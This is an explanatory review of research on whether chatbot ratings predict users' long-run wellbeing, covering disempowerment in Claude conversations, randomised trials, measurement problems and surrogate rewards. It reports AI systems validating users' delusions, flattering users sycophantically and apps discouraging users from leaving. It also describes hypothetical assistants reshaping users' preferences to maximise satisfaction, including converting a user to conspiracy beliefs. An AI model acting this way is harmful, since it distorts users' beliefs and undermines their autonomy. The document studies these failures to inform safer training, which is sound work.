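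About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, most commonly because the chatbot validated what the user already believed, including stories of persecution and claims to be a prophet. Severe potential to distort value judgments was rarer, as was severe potential to distort actions, but each occurred in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. With moderate cases of any kind included, the rate was about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle, 5% for health and wellness, and under 1% for software development.

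Some conversations showed signs that the harm had already happened. The researchers found users acting on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and acting against their own values in 0.018%. Some had sent a partner or relative a message drafted by Claude and regretted it at once. These rates are probably too low, because someone who regrets following the advice may never return to the chatbot to say so.

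### Approval of those conversations

To see whether users liked these conversations, Sharma and colleagues examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average rated conversation. The pattern was consistent across subjects, so differences in subject matter don't seem to explain it.

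When the transcript suggested that the harm had happened, ratings depended on the kind of harm. Users who appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it still gave more thumbs-up than average. Approval was well below average among users who appeared to have acted against their values or adopted a value judgment that wasn't their own. The researchers often identified these cases by expressions of regret, so the low ratings partly reflect how the cases were selected. Even so, the difference would make sense if people rate a conversation lower once they notice that it has harmed them, since someone who still believes the false claim hasn't noticed.

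A developer who trained on these ratings would probably reward some harmful conversations, but the comparison can't show how many. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful response. The people who rate conversations are also unrepresentative, and the mix of raters may change over time. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose during 2025. Claude's behaviour may have changed, or better models may have given people fewer failed tasks to complain about, so personal conversations made up a larger share of the ratings.

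Users may also have good reasons to approve. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that approval could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". Someone who finds it hard to write a resignation letter might ask for a complete draft, send it unchanged and be glad they did. A classifier given only the request and the draft could flag the conversation even though the letter expressed exactly what the user wanted.

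The researchers also tested whether one of Anthropic's reward models, which the company had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses, would discourage disempowering ones. They generated 360 artificial prompts designed to draw out disempowering responses, for example by having a user ask the chatbot to make a moral judgment for them. For each prompt, they sampled 32 responses from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used another Claude model to label which ones supported disempowerment. They then used the reward model to pick the best response from increasingly large sets.

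Stronger selection barely changed the share of disempowering responses. The model's labels were noisy, sometimes differing between nearly identical responses, so the test could have missed a modest effect. But a reward model that always avoided disempowering responses would have sharply reduced their share. On prompts like these, a developer who added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward could not count on the existing reward model to counteract any resulting push toward disempowering responses.

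## How do people fare after weeks of using chatbots?

A thumbs-up or a transcript doesn't record what happens after the conversation, so researchers have to question the same people later to find out whether the responses they liked left them better off. The most informative study would randomly assign people to different chatbots, collect their ratings, and measure their wellbeing weeks later. Few studies have done all three, but several randomised trials since 2025 come close.

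### Following a chatbot's advice

The largest trial comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues recruited a representative UK sample of 2,302 people, who each had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o (*People readily follow personal advice from AI*, 2025). In eight of the nine randomly assigned groups, the model gave advice about the participant's health, career or relationships. These groups differed in whether the model's instructions stressed safety, whether the instructions called for concrete steps, and whether the model had personal information about the participant. The control group talked to GPT-4o about hobbies. About 95% of participants answered further questions two to three weeks later.

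Of the people who had received personal advice, 75.6% said they had followed it. In the control group, where the model made suggestions about hobbies, 59.5% said the same. People seemed about as willing to follow advice on serious matters as on trivial ones. More than 60% said they had followed the model's advice even when an automated grader judged the stakes to be high.

The researchers combined ten questionnaires on mood, depression, anxiety and other aspects of wellbeing into a single score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had received advice scored 0.09 lower than those who had talked about hobbies. Such scores usually have a standard deviation of about 1, so the difference was small. By the follow-up it had shrunk to 0.02, with a 95% interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. Talking about hobbies had briefly improved the control group's wellbeing, so the early difference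 doesn't by itself show that anyone's wellbeing fell. Luettgau and colleagues nonetheless sometimes describe it as advice making people feel worse.

Giving the model personal information about users modestly raised the share who followed its advice, from 73.6% to 77.7%. It also raised users' wellbeing at follow-up slightly, by 0.05. But people who received personalised advice ended up no better off than the control group, so the information may only have offset a slight disadvantage of discussing problems.

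People who followed the advice improved by 0.11 more at follow-up than those who ignored it. This may not mean that the advice worked, because in the control group, following suggestions about hobbies was associated with an improvement of 0.17. Someone who is ready to change something in their life may be more likely both to take advice and to feel better a few weeks later. Between 6% and 8% of participants got markedly worse on short screening tests for depression or anxiety, but the rate was similar in every group, including the control group.

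Participants rated the advice right after the conversation, so the trial collected ratings and later wellbeing from the same people. But the main analysis relates the ratings to whether people followed the advice, not to how they felt weeks later. People were more likely to follow advice if they had said they intended to or had found it surprising. Beyond these two factors, their rating of the advice's value did not clearly predict whether they followed it.

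The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. It tests what personal advice adds to a friendly chat, but can't show whether either is better than no conversation.

### Better-liked chatbots

A developer choosing between two models needs to know whether the one people rate higher also leaves them better off. Two trials lasting several weeks allow this comparison because they include ratings and outcomes from the same people.

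In a four-week trial of relationship-seeking chatbots with 2,028 participants, Kirk and colleagues varied the chatbot's warmth and randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional topics or UK policy. They measured participants' depression, anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social connections before and after the month, and combined the answers into scores for emotional and social health.

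The other trial tested flattery. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Over three weeks, people in the chatbot groups had 12 conversations about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

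| Comparison | Ratings of the chatbot | Later outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship-seeking or relationship-avoiding (Kirk and colleagues) | 7.4 points out of 100 more engaging, 5.4 more likeable, no clear difference in helpfulness | Emotional health 0.00 SD, social health +0.04 SD; neither clearly different from zero |
| Emotional topics or policy topics (Kirk and colleagues) | 2.1 points more likeable, 4.3 less helpful | Emotional health −0.06 SD |
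| Sycophantic or neutral (Ibrahim and colleagues) | More understanding and more helpful | Satisfaction with social interactions −0.20 SD; no clear difference in time spent with other people |

*Differences are for the first option compared with the second. SD stands for standard deviations.*

The first row is the clearest evidence that higher ratings do not necessarily bring higher wellbeing. The 95% interval for emotional health runs from −0.05 to 0.05, so the trial was large enough to rule out all but a very small average effect. People felt about 2.5 points more positive after talking to the relationship-seeking versions than to the relationship-avoiding ones, but this difference faded over the month.

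In this trial, liking and wanting diverged on average, and participants felt less understood as the weeks passed. Yet by the end of the month, people given the relationship-seeking versions were 5.8 points out of 100 more inclined to seek AI companionship in future than those given the relationship-avoiding ones.

A parallel trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests that the daily emotional conversations in the second row did no harm, but that people missed a small benefit they could have had from talking about something else. In the parallel trial, 1,506 people talked to a chatbot once and returned a month later. People who had spent the month on emotional topics had about the same emotional health as this group, while those who had discussed policy did better by a reported 0.09 standard deviations. The interval printed with that figure is oddly lopsided, running from 0.08 to 0.25. The researchers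 also did not randomly assign people between the two trials, so the groups may have differed from the start.

In the third row, participants rated the sycophantic chatbot higher than the neutral one, but those who used it were less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70). A drop of that size, 0.20 standard deviations, would move the median person to about the 42nd percentile. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that effortless understanding from a chatbot makes other people seem less understanding by comparison. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by the chatbot, compared with 0.13 points in the sycophantic group.

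This result needs some caution because social satisfaction was an exploratory measure. Three of the four main outcomes showed no clear difference between the sycophantic and neutral groups: feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility, and seeing oneself as better than others. The fourth, how readily people would turn to the chatbot for advice instead of friends and family, was higher in the sycophantic group. General mood did not differ. The contrast between the two chatbots was also unusually sharp, because the researchers chose topics on which the user might be making a mistake and used a second pass by the model to remove validating language from the neutral version's responses.

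Asking users how helpful a response was, instead of how much they liked it, would have avoided the problem fairly well in Kirk and colleagues' trial. Participants there rated the relationship-seeking versions no more helpful than the others, and rated policy conversations more helpful than emotional ones. But Ibrahim and colleagues' participants rated the sycophantic chatbot more helpful as well as more understanding. When another 500 people tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were no more likely than the other participants to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

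*When LLMs Can't Help* (Li, Balloccu and colleagues, 2025) compared annotators' preferences with users' outcomes in a smaller trial. A language model rewrote the stock messages of a diet-coaching chatbot, and twenty crowd workers preferred the rewritten version about 65% of the time. In the seven-week trial that followed, 81 other people received the stock messages, the rewritten ones, or the rewritten ones plus counselling from a language model. Neither the rewriting nor the counselling consistently improved people's diets or moods. Of 18 comparisons between groups on calories and nutrients, one was statistically significant, which is about what chance would produce. With fewer than 30 people in each group, the trial could detect only a large benefit.

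These results mean developers can't assume that a higher-rated chatbot will do users more good. But the results don't show that higher-rated chatbots are usually worse for users, because researchers chose to test warmth and flattery, which they suspected would appeal to people without helping them. In a trial comparing a competent model with one that makes frequent mistakes, people might well rate the competent model higher and also benefit more from it.

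### Two weeks without AI

Raters compare chatbot responses with each other rather than with alternatives such as asking a friend, so a response can deserve its high rating and still replace something better. Social media researchers have studied this kind of displacement by paying people to stay off a platform, and in 2026 a team based mostly at Stanford University used the same method to study AI assistants.

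In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They asked a random half to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages. Most participants (84%) used ChatGPT most often for work and other practical tasks rather than for company.

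Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, enough to move the median person to about the 46th percentile of loneliness. The two-week group also saw more people in person and felt more supported. Their emotional state, a broader measure of wellbeing and the time they spent working did not clearly change. Some said they had asked relatives for recipes or talked through ideas with colleagues, where they would normally have asked a chatbot. Advice from these people could be worse than ChatGPT's, but asking for it still gave participants contact with family or colleagues.

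The result is less certain because 26% of the one-day group had stopped answering by the end of the two weeks, compared with 14% of the two-week group, who stood to earn an $80 bonus instead of $5.71. If mainly people with busy social lives left the one-day group, those who remained would have looked lonelier than the full group. Zhao and colleagues reweighted the data to account for measured differences between those who stayed and those who left, and got similar estimates. Participants also knew what they had given up, and may have expected to become more sociable.

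Among the 442 people who answered another survey two weeks later, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. The two-week group reported using AI less than the one-day group, but the ChatGPT records that 326 people shared showed no clear difference in use. If the lasting effect is real, it may be because people got into the habit of asking other people while the chatbot was unavailable.

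The experiment did not compare ratings with outcomes, but it suggests a downside that raters would miss when comparing two responses, since both come from the chatbot.

### Where chatbots have helped

Several studies found benefits, some of them lasting for weeks. The gain is easiest to see immediately after a conversation. Heffner and colleagues had participants discuss assigned topics with a chatbot and asked 193 other people to write journal entries on the same topics. People were happier after talking to the chatbot than after journaling on nine of the twelve topics, and the advantage was larger for painful topics such as guilt and depression. The two groups' opening messages were similar in length and tone, which suggests that the chatbot's replies made the difference. But each conversation lasted about five minutes and each journal entry took only about one, and the researchers did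 not check whether the happiness lasted. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, the benefit of talking about hobbies disappeared within three weeks.

A single session can have a longer effect when it targets a specific problem. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) describes a trial of a chatbot designed to help people rethink their beliefs about a breakup. In an exploratory comparison of the 173 people who responded a month later, distress had fallen by 9.8 points in the group that used the chatbot and 7.3 points in the control group, a difference of 0.26 standard deviations. Most of the chatbot group's improvement would therefore have happened without the chatbot.

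The most favourable result over several weeks comes from a trial of Flourish, a wellbeing app whose chatbot suggests activities such as giving someone a compliment or going for a walk. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, randomly assigned 486 students at three US colleges to the app or a waiting list, and asked the app group to use it at least twice a week. After six weeks, the app group reported more positive feelings than the waiting-list group by 0.33 standard deviations, enough to move the median student to about the 63rd percentile. The app group also gained slightly more in resilience and belonging. Negative feelings, depression, anxiety and stress did not improve.

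Students on the waiting list knew they didn't have the app, so some of the difference could come from the app group's expectations. The trial also can't separate the chatbot's effects from those of the activities it recommended. In written comments, 22% of app users credited the chatbot with a benefit and 8% credited the activities. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third, Julian De Freitas, advises the company and owns shares in it. De Freitas also led the study of farewells in which Flourish was the only one of six apps that never tried to stop people from leaving.

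### Growing used to a chatbot

People's opinions of chatbots also change with use, which makes it harder to compare ratings with later outcomes. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind trial, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. One version of the chatbot used summaries of the previous days' conversations, another used a long survey about the participant, and a third used no personal information.

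In Akbulut and colleagues' study, people found the chatbot more useful and more competent with each session, and felt closer to it, whichever version they had. Personalisation made no clear difference to these ratings. At first, people were less receptive to advice from the two personalised versions, whereas Luettgau and colleagues had found that personal information made people more likely to follow advice. The ratings may have risen partly because of who stayed, since the analysis covered only people who finished all five sessions. Akbulut and colleagues did not report an effect on wellbeing, so it is unclear whether people benefited more as their ratings rose.

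Participants also became less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice, except in the group whose chatbot used the survey. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't establish that the conversations caused this change.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, found a similar shift in preferences. In two experiments, people said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a person or an AI, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other for five minutes. People rated the AI's support above a human's only if they had asked for the AI. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, even if they had originally asked for a person. Their willingness to return was therefore a poor guide to whether the AI had supported them better than a person would have.

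Shi and colleagues also analysed preferences in a 28-day trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Daily conversations moved people's preferences towards AI and away from other people, but only when the conversations were about personal matters.

### Time spent and loneliness

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the main report on that trial. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned them to one of nine combinations of format and topic. The formats were text, a neutral voice and a more expressive voice. The topics were personal, non-personal or the participant's choice.

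Over the four weeks, participants became slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Every participant used a chatbot, so these changes could have been due to the time of year, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge. Differences between the groups were small. For the same amount of daily use, people with the neutral voice ended up about 0.04 points less lonely than those using text, on a scale from 1 to 4. Even that difference is hard to interpret, because the voices led people to talk for longer, so holding time constant means comparing unusually heavy text users with typical voice users.

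The trial is better known for finding that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier at the end, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their answers at the start. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the first five minutes. Someone who fell out with a friend in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result, and adjusting for answers given before the quarrel couldn't correct for that. The trial was not designed to compare ratings with wellbeing, although people who trusted the chatbot more tended to become more dependent on it.

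Average effects can also hide what happens to a small group. In the companion paper *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used automated classifiers to look for signs of emotional use in more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of those signs. The researchers also surveyed users of ChatGPT's voice mode and received 4,076 responses. The heaviest users were slightly more likely than others to regard ChatGPT as a friend, though only a minority of either group did. A trial in which the average person talks for about five minutes a day includes few such users.

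In the longest study, *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. They measured life satisfaction, positive and negative feelings, loneliness, belonging and social support as parts of wellbeing. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later, and people who used them intensively at that point had lower wellbeing. The estimated indirect link between early use and later wellbeing, through continued use, was tiny, with wellbeing 0.03 standard deviations lower for each additional standard deviation of early use. Early use had no clear direct link to later wellbeing.

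Zhang and colleagues found that heavier users spent less time with other people in person, which could explain their lower wellbeing. But the second survey measured chatbot use, time with other people and wellbeing at the same time, so it can't show which came first. A user whose closest friends had moved away during the year might well have reported using the chatbot more, seeing people less and feeling worse, without the chatbot causing any of these changes.

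Another problem is that 63% of participants did not return. Nearly 60% of the original group had left the platform the researchers used to recruit them. Those who returned had started with lower wellbeing and had used chatbots less intensively than those who did not. The researchers adjusted for these differences, but no adjustment can show whether the intensive users who did not return were thriving or struggling. The survey also measured use without asking for ratings, so its results are more informative about engagement as a guide to wellbeing than about users' approval.

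If heavy use does lower wellbeing, the randomised trials may have missed it because they required only a few minutes of use a day. If instead unhappy people turn to chatbots more, limiting their use wouldn't make them happier and could take away something they value. Zhao and colleagues' experiment helps separate these explanations because the researchers decided who gave up AI. It supports the view that using AI can make people slightly lonelier, but people who had used it more each day did not benefit more from giving it up. The benefit was larger for those who had used ChatGPT for longer overall, which would make sense if it had gradually replaced asking other people.

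## Why is long-run wellbeing hard to measure and to train on?

To train a chatbot on users' long-run wellbeing, a developer would have to start with questionnaires like those in these trials. Users answer questions about both life satisfaction and recent feelings by choosing a number on a scale that has no physical unit, so two users with the same wellbeing may answer 7 and 8.

### Differences in how people use a scale

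Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, measured how differently people use rating scales. They asked about 3,350 online workers to rate their wellbeing from 0 to 100 and to answer calibration questions, which should have the same true answer for everyone, such as how dark a circle on the screen is. People who gave high numbers on the calibration questions also tended to rate their wellbeing highly.

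Two quantities describe each person's habits well. A "shifter" moves all of their answers up or down, and a "stretcher" sets how much of the scale they use. If two people's lives improve equally, the one with a stretcher of 1 might report a gain of 10 points and the one with a stretcher of 0.5 a gain of 5. When the researchers corrected for these habits and for random error in the answers, the variance in wellbeing between people fell by more than half.

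Random assignment removes much of the problem, because two large groups will contain a similar mix of answering habits. Comparing people's answers with their own earlier ones also cancels out any shifter that stays constant. But habits can change. Over about seven weeks, nearly 90% of the variation in people's stretchers persisted, but only about half of the variation in their shifters did. Random changes of this kind add noise to a trial, whereas a chatbot that changed how its own users answered would bias the result.

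### Comparing averages

Even if everyone used the scale in the same way, the step from 5 to 6 might not represent the same gain in wellbeing as the step from 8 to 9. Suppose that, out of ten users, a chatbot moves five from 5 to 6, moves four from 9 to 8, and leaves one unchanged. The average rating rises by 0.1. But if the step between 8 and 9 represents twice as much wellbeing as the step between 5 and 6, average wellbeing has fallen by 0.3 of the smaller step.

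In *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, Bond and Lang (2019) argue that this problem affects almost every comparison of average happiness. They consider questions with a few ordered answers, such as "very", "pretty" and "not too happy", each of which covers a range of feelings. With three answers and no further assumptions, group A is certain to be happier on average than group B only if nobody in A gives the lowest answer, nobody in B gives the highest, and the share of A giving the highest answer is at least as large as the share of B giving the middle one. In a 2018 companion paper, Bond and Lang checked nine prominent areas of research, including the effects of marriage, children and disability on happiness, and found that none met these conditions.

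Researchers usually add an assumption, such as that happiness follows a bell curve in each group. Bond and Lang show that this settles the ranking only if happiness varies by exactly the same amount in both groups. Otherwise, stretching one end of the scale can reverse it. If a group has mean μ and standard deviation σ on the bell curve, and c sets the strength of the stretch, its new average is

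exp(cμ + c²σ²/2)

Suppose users of chatbot A have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, while users of chatbot B have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.1. On the bell curve, A's users are happier on average, but after the stretch B's users are happier on average whenever c is above about 0.95. Happiness at that value of c would still be less skewed than incomes in the United States, so the stretch is not absurd.

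*Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2026) summarises several replies from other researchers. One is to compare medians, since rescaling doesn't change who is in the middle, though a median can miss harm to a minority. Another is to record how long people take to answer. People tend to decide faster when their feelings are far from the boundary between two answers, so response times contain information about feelings within each category.

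Kaiser and Lepinteur also tested how unequal the steps are in practice, and found in experiments that most people used the scale in a close to linear way. They then reproduced 28,000 estimates from 73 economics papers on wellbeing. A plausible rescaling could reverse the direction of about 25% of the estimates, compared with about 60% for any rescaling that kept the answers in order. Estimates with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 could easily lose their statistical significance, while those with p-values below 0.001 mostly kept it.

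So Bond and Lang's objection is correct in principle but usually less damaging in practice. It is most serious for small, imprecise effects, which are common in chatbot trials. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that the relative sizes of effects were much less stable than their directions, which is a bigger problem for training than for research. A researcher may only want to know which of two chatbots is better, but a reward must also reflect how much better it is, because training will trade small losses for many users for a large gain for a few.

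### Adaptation and missing answers

The result also depends on when the developer asks. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which calls for chatbots optimised for wellbeing, cites evidence that people get used to improvements, so a short-term gain may not last. Someone whose bakery succeeds might report a life satisfaction of 8 after a month and return to their old score of 7 after a year. They may have got used to success and feel no better than before, or they may still feel better but expect more from a life they would call an 8. Benjamin and colleagues point out that such a change in scale use can look like adaptation. A developer who mistook the second case for the first would undervalue the advice.

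Many people never answer the later survey, which biases the result if the chatbot affects who answers. Suppose two chatbots are equally good, and half of each one's users would score 8 and half would score 5, for a true average of 6.5. With the first chatbot, 40% of each half return the survey, and their average is 6.5. With the second, 40% of the users who would score 8 return it but only 20% of those who would score 5, which gives an average of 7. The second chatbot appears better by a third of a standard deviation, a larger effect than most of the trials found.

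A developer could try to fill the gaps with records of behaviour, but these have a similar weakness. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, summarise a workshop of experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. They note that short experiments contain too many highly active users and may miss anyone who doesn't open the app during the test. Such an experiment could easily miss someone who gave up on a chatbot after bad advice.

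### How many people a trial needs

Suppose a developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a real effect with a two-sided 5% test. If the effect is d standard deviations, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

people who complete the final survey. The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Halving the effect quadruples the number. The last column of the table assumes that 37% of people return, as in the year-long study of Character.AI users.

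| Effect (standard deviations) | Final answers needed per group | Recruits needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 390 | 1,060 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 4,240 |
| 0.05 | 6,300 | 17,000 |
| 0.01 | 157,000 | 424,000 |

An average effect as small as 0.01 standard deviations can still matter. Average wellbeing falls by that much if a chatbot leaves 2% of its users worse off by half a standard deviation and doesn't affect the rest.

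Measuring everyone's wellbeing at the start reduces the sample a study needs. If starting and final answers have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the starting answers cuts the required sample by about half, so detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations would take about 3,200 final answers per group. Recruiting more people makes up for the precision lost to dropout, but it doesn't remove the bias that arises when unhappy users are more likely to leave.

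A company with hundreds of millions of users could recruit 17,000 people per group for one comparison, but doing so for every decision would be difficult. Sigerson and colleagues report that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run 10,000 to 100,000 or more experiments a year, typically lasting three days to three months. Testing 10,000 changes with two groups of 17,000 each would take 340 million recruits, unless the same people took part in many trials at once.

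### Dividing the credit

A trial can compare two finished chatbots, but training requires knowing which responses to make more likely. A rater's choice between two responses applies to just those two, while a survey answer at the end of a month reflects everything the chatbot wrote to that user, perhaps 300 responses, and everything else that happened to them. Working out which responses contributed to the survey answer is called credit assignment.

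Suppose the chatbot accounts for 1% of the variation in users' wellbeing at the end of the month, equivalent to a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups of equal size. If 300 responses contribute equally and independently, each accounts for 1/30,000 of the variation. Detecting one response's effect with the same 80% power would take about 235,000 users. The developer could instead give all 300 responses equal credit, but training would then reward a soup recipe as much as a warning about the bakery's rent.

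Denton and colleagues add that personal and social influences on users make it hard to attribute long-run outcomes to particular model behaviours. A user who has just separated from a partner will probably report lower wellbeing however good the model's advice was. Diary studies and surveys that follow people over time are also hard to run on a large scale, and their results usually arrive too late to change the model being studied. Simulating the outcomes would avoid the wait, but it would yield predictions about users' lives rather than observations of them.

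Anderson and colleagues describe three signals that could stand in for a single late answer, from cheapest to most expensive:

- A developer could score each response for features that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as whether it encourages the user to consider another person's perspective. Researchers would first have to check that these features predict outcomes that matter.
- A second model could predict the eventual outcome from the conversation so far, giving the chatbot a reward after every response.
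- Raters or users could compare whole conversations by their later results, such as how much the user regretted a decision. This avoids dividing the credit, but someone still has to collect the results.

With the second signal, the reward for each response can be the change in predicted life satisfaction. If the prediction is 6.2 before a response and 6.5 after it, the reward is 0.3. If the next response lowers the prediction to 6.4, its reward is -0.1. Over a conversation, the rewards add up to the final prediction minus the first one, so the chatbot can't gain extra reward by repeatedly worrying and then reassuring the user. But errors in the predictions carry over into the rewards.

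### Predicting the long run from the short run

Economists have a more formal version of this idea. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines two datasets. One comes from an experiment that records short-run measures, called surrogates, but ends before the long-run outcome. The other has both the surrogates and the outcome for each person, but doesn't come from an experiment. The researchers use the second dataset to predict the outcome from the surrogates, and call this prediction the surrogate index. They then calculate the index for everyone in the experiment and compare its average in the treatment and control groups.

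Suppose that in the long-running data, each extra point of "I feel clear about my decision" is associated with life satisfaction 0.10 points higher a year later, and each extra evening a week with friends is associated with life satisfaction 0.20 points higher. A new chatbot raises clarity by 0.5 points and reduces evenings with friends by 0.1 a week. In a simple linear model, the predicted effect on life satisfaction a year later is 0.5 × 0.10 − 0.1 × 0.20 = +0.03 points.

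The key assumption, surrogacy, is that once the surrogates and people's prior characteristics are known, knowing which chatbot someone used doesn't help predict the long-run outcome. In practice, the chatbot must affect later life satisfaction only through clarity and evenings with friends, and no hidden factor can influence both these measures and life satisfaction. The method also assumes that the experiment assigned people to chatbots at random or in some equivalent way, and that the surrogates relate to the outcome in the same way in both datasets.

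The method can work well when these assumptions roughly hold. Athey and colleagues tested it on a job-training programme in California by setting aside the long-run results from one site, Riverside, and predicting them with data from three others. Employment, earnings and benefit records from the first six quarters gave estimates close to the effects measured over nine years. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that estimates from a surrogate index after the first month were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months.

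*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used the first 14 days of Netflix experiments to predict the results at 63 days. Conclusions based on the predictions agreed with those based on the actual 63-day results about 95% of the time. The predictions identified 79%, by one measure, and 65%, by another, of the changes that the 63-day results would have favoured launching.

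In these successes, the surrogates were mostly early versions of the outcome itself, such as early employment for later employment. Sigerson and colleagues report that such simple surrogates are often hard to beat. The equivalent for wellbeing would be an early wellbeing survey, which has all the problems of the later one except the long wait. If a developer uses features of the conversation instead, the link to later wellbeing is less direct, and a hidden cause is more likely to affect both. For example, a naturally contented person may report both clear decisions and a good life, so the index would attribute to clear decisions some wellbeing that is due to temperament. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that such hidden causes make the index overestimate long-run effects and can even conceal a long-run loss when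 there is a short-run gain.

### What training does to a surrogate

Using the index as a reward adds another problem. Athey and colleagues give the example of online advertising. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked were often interested in the product, so clicks predicted purchases. A misleading advertisement attracts clicks without creating interest, so clicks no longer predict purchases. Athey and colleagues suggest using several surrogates, such as clicks and time spent on the seller's website, which should reduce the error.

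Training a chatbot on the index would unintentionally favour responses that exploit such failures. In the earlier example, users probably felt clear about a decision because they had thought it through. Suppose the trained chatbot gives a confident one-line verdict instead, and this raises clarity by 2 points. The index would predict a gain of 0.20 in life satisfaction, but actual life satisfaction might not change, or might fall if users stop checking whether they can afford the rent. Surrogacy, which held for the old chatbot's responses, would then fail for the new ones, and the index would be overoptimised in the same way as a reward model.

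A participant at the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe gave a similar example. Suppose that in past experiments, engagement after 7 days predicted engagement after 60. A team could raise 7-day engagement by sending everyone a notification on the seventh day, but it would then no longer reliably predict 60-day engagement.

Participants thought that effects rarely change direction between the short run and the long run, but changes to content quality were among the exceptions. Facebook removed some quality measures from its ranking for a random group of users. The measures that limited clickbait and low-quality pages full of ads had the biggest impact. After one month, the group was more active than other users by most metrics, but after two years it was less active. YouTube lost 0.5% of watch time three weeks after it demoted "trashy" videos, but by three months watch time had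 risen above the comparison group's.

Flattery is closer to clickbait than to most product changes, since it may please people at first and serve them badly later. So the general rule that effects keep their direction over time is less reassuring about chatbot ratings than it first appears. These examples also measured engagement as the long-run outcome, not users' wellbeing. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment, even for checking whether a surrogate works.

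### Preferences that the chatbot can change

Even if a developer solved these problems and could record exactly how satisfied each user was, the chatbot might still influence what satisfies them. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat more healthily. The developer trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health worked better than encouraging her to change her diet. Alice ends up truly satisfied, but this outcome would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

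The paper models this by letting the user's way of judging outcomes, θ, change over time in response to what the system does. In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and would score the first one −100. Seeing it makes him a conspiracy theorist, after which he scores each one +100. For a system that adds up the scores Bob gives at each step, the total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three, so it will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

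The developer therefore has to decide whether to use Bob's judgment from before the change, his judgment from after it, or some combination. Carroll and colleagues compare eight options.

| Judgment that sets the reward | Cost |
|---|---|
| The user's at each moment | Rewards changing users into people who are easier to satisfy |
| The user's at the end | Ignores all earlier objections, so it gives even more freedom to influence |
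| The user's at the start | Can lock in views the user would have outgrown, or pursue a goal that makes them miserable |
| The user's as it would have developed without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve on that path, and can still reward unwanted influence |
| The user's at each moment, with no influence allowed on how it develops | Can leave the system able to do little or nothing |
| The user's about the next step only | Makes the system less capable, and still rewards tricks that work at once, such as clickbait |
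| One version of the user that the developer considers correct | Someone has to choose that version, and pursuing its goals can still change the user |
| Every version the user could become, with all of them at least as well off as without the AI | Often permits only doing nothing |

A survey at the end of a month or year most resembles the second row. Suppose a chatbot gradually persuades the would-be baker to value security over independence. The user keeps their job, stops thinking about bread and reports high life satisfaction a year later. The chatbot succeeded by that later judgment but may have failed by the user's original one. Neither judgment is obviously right, since people also change their priorities for good reasons.

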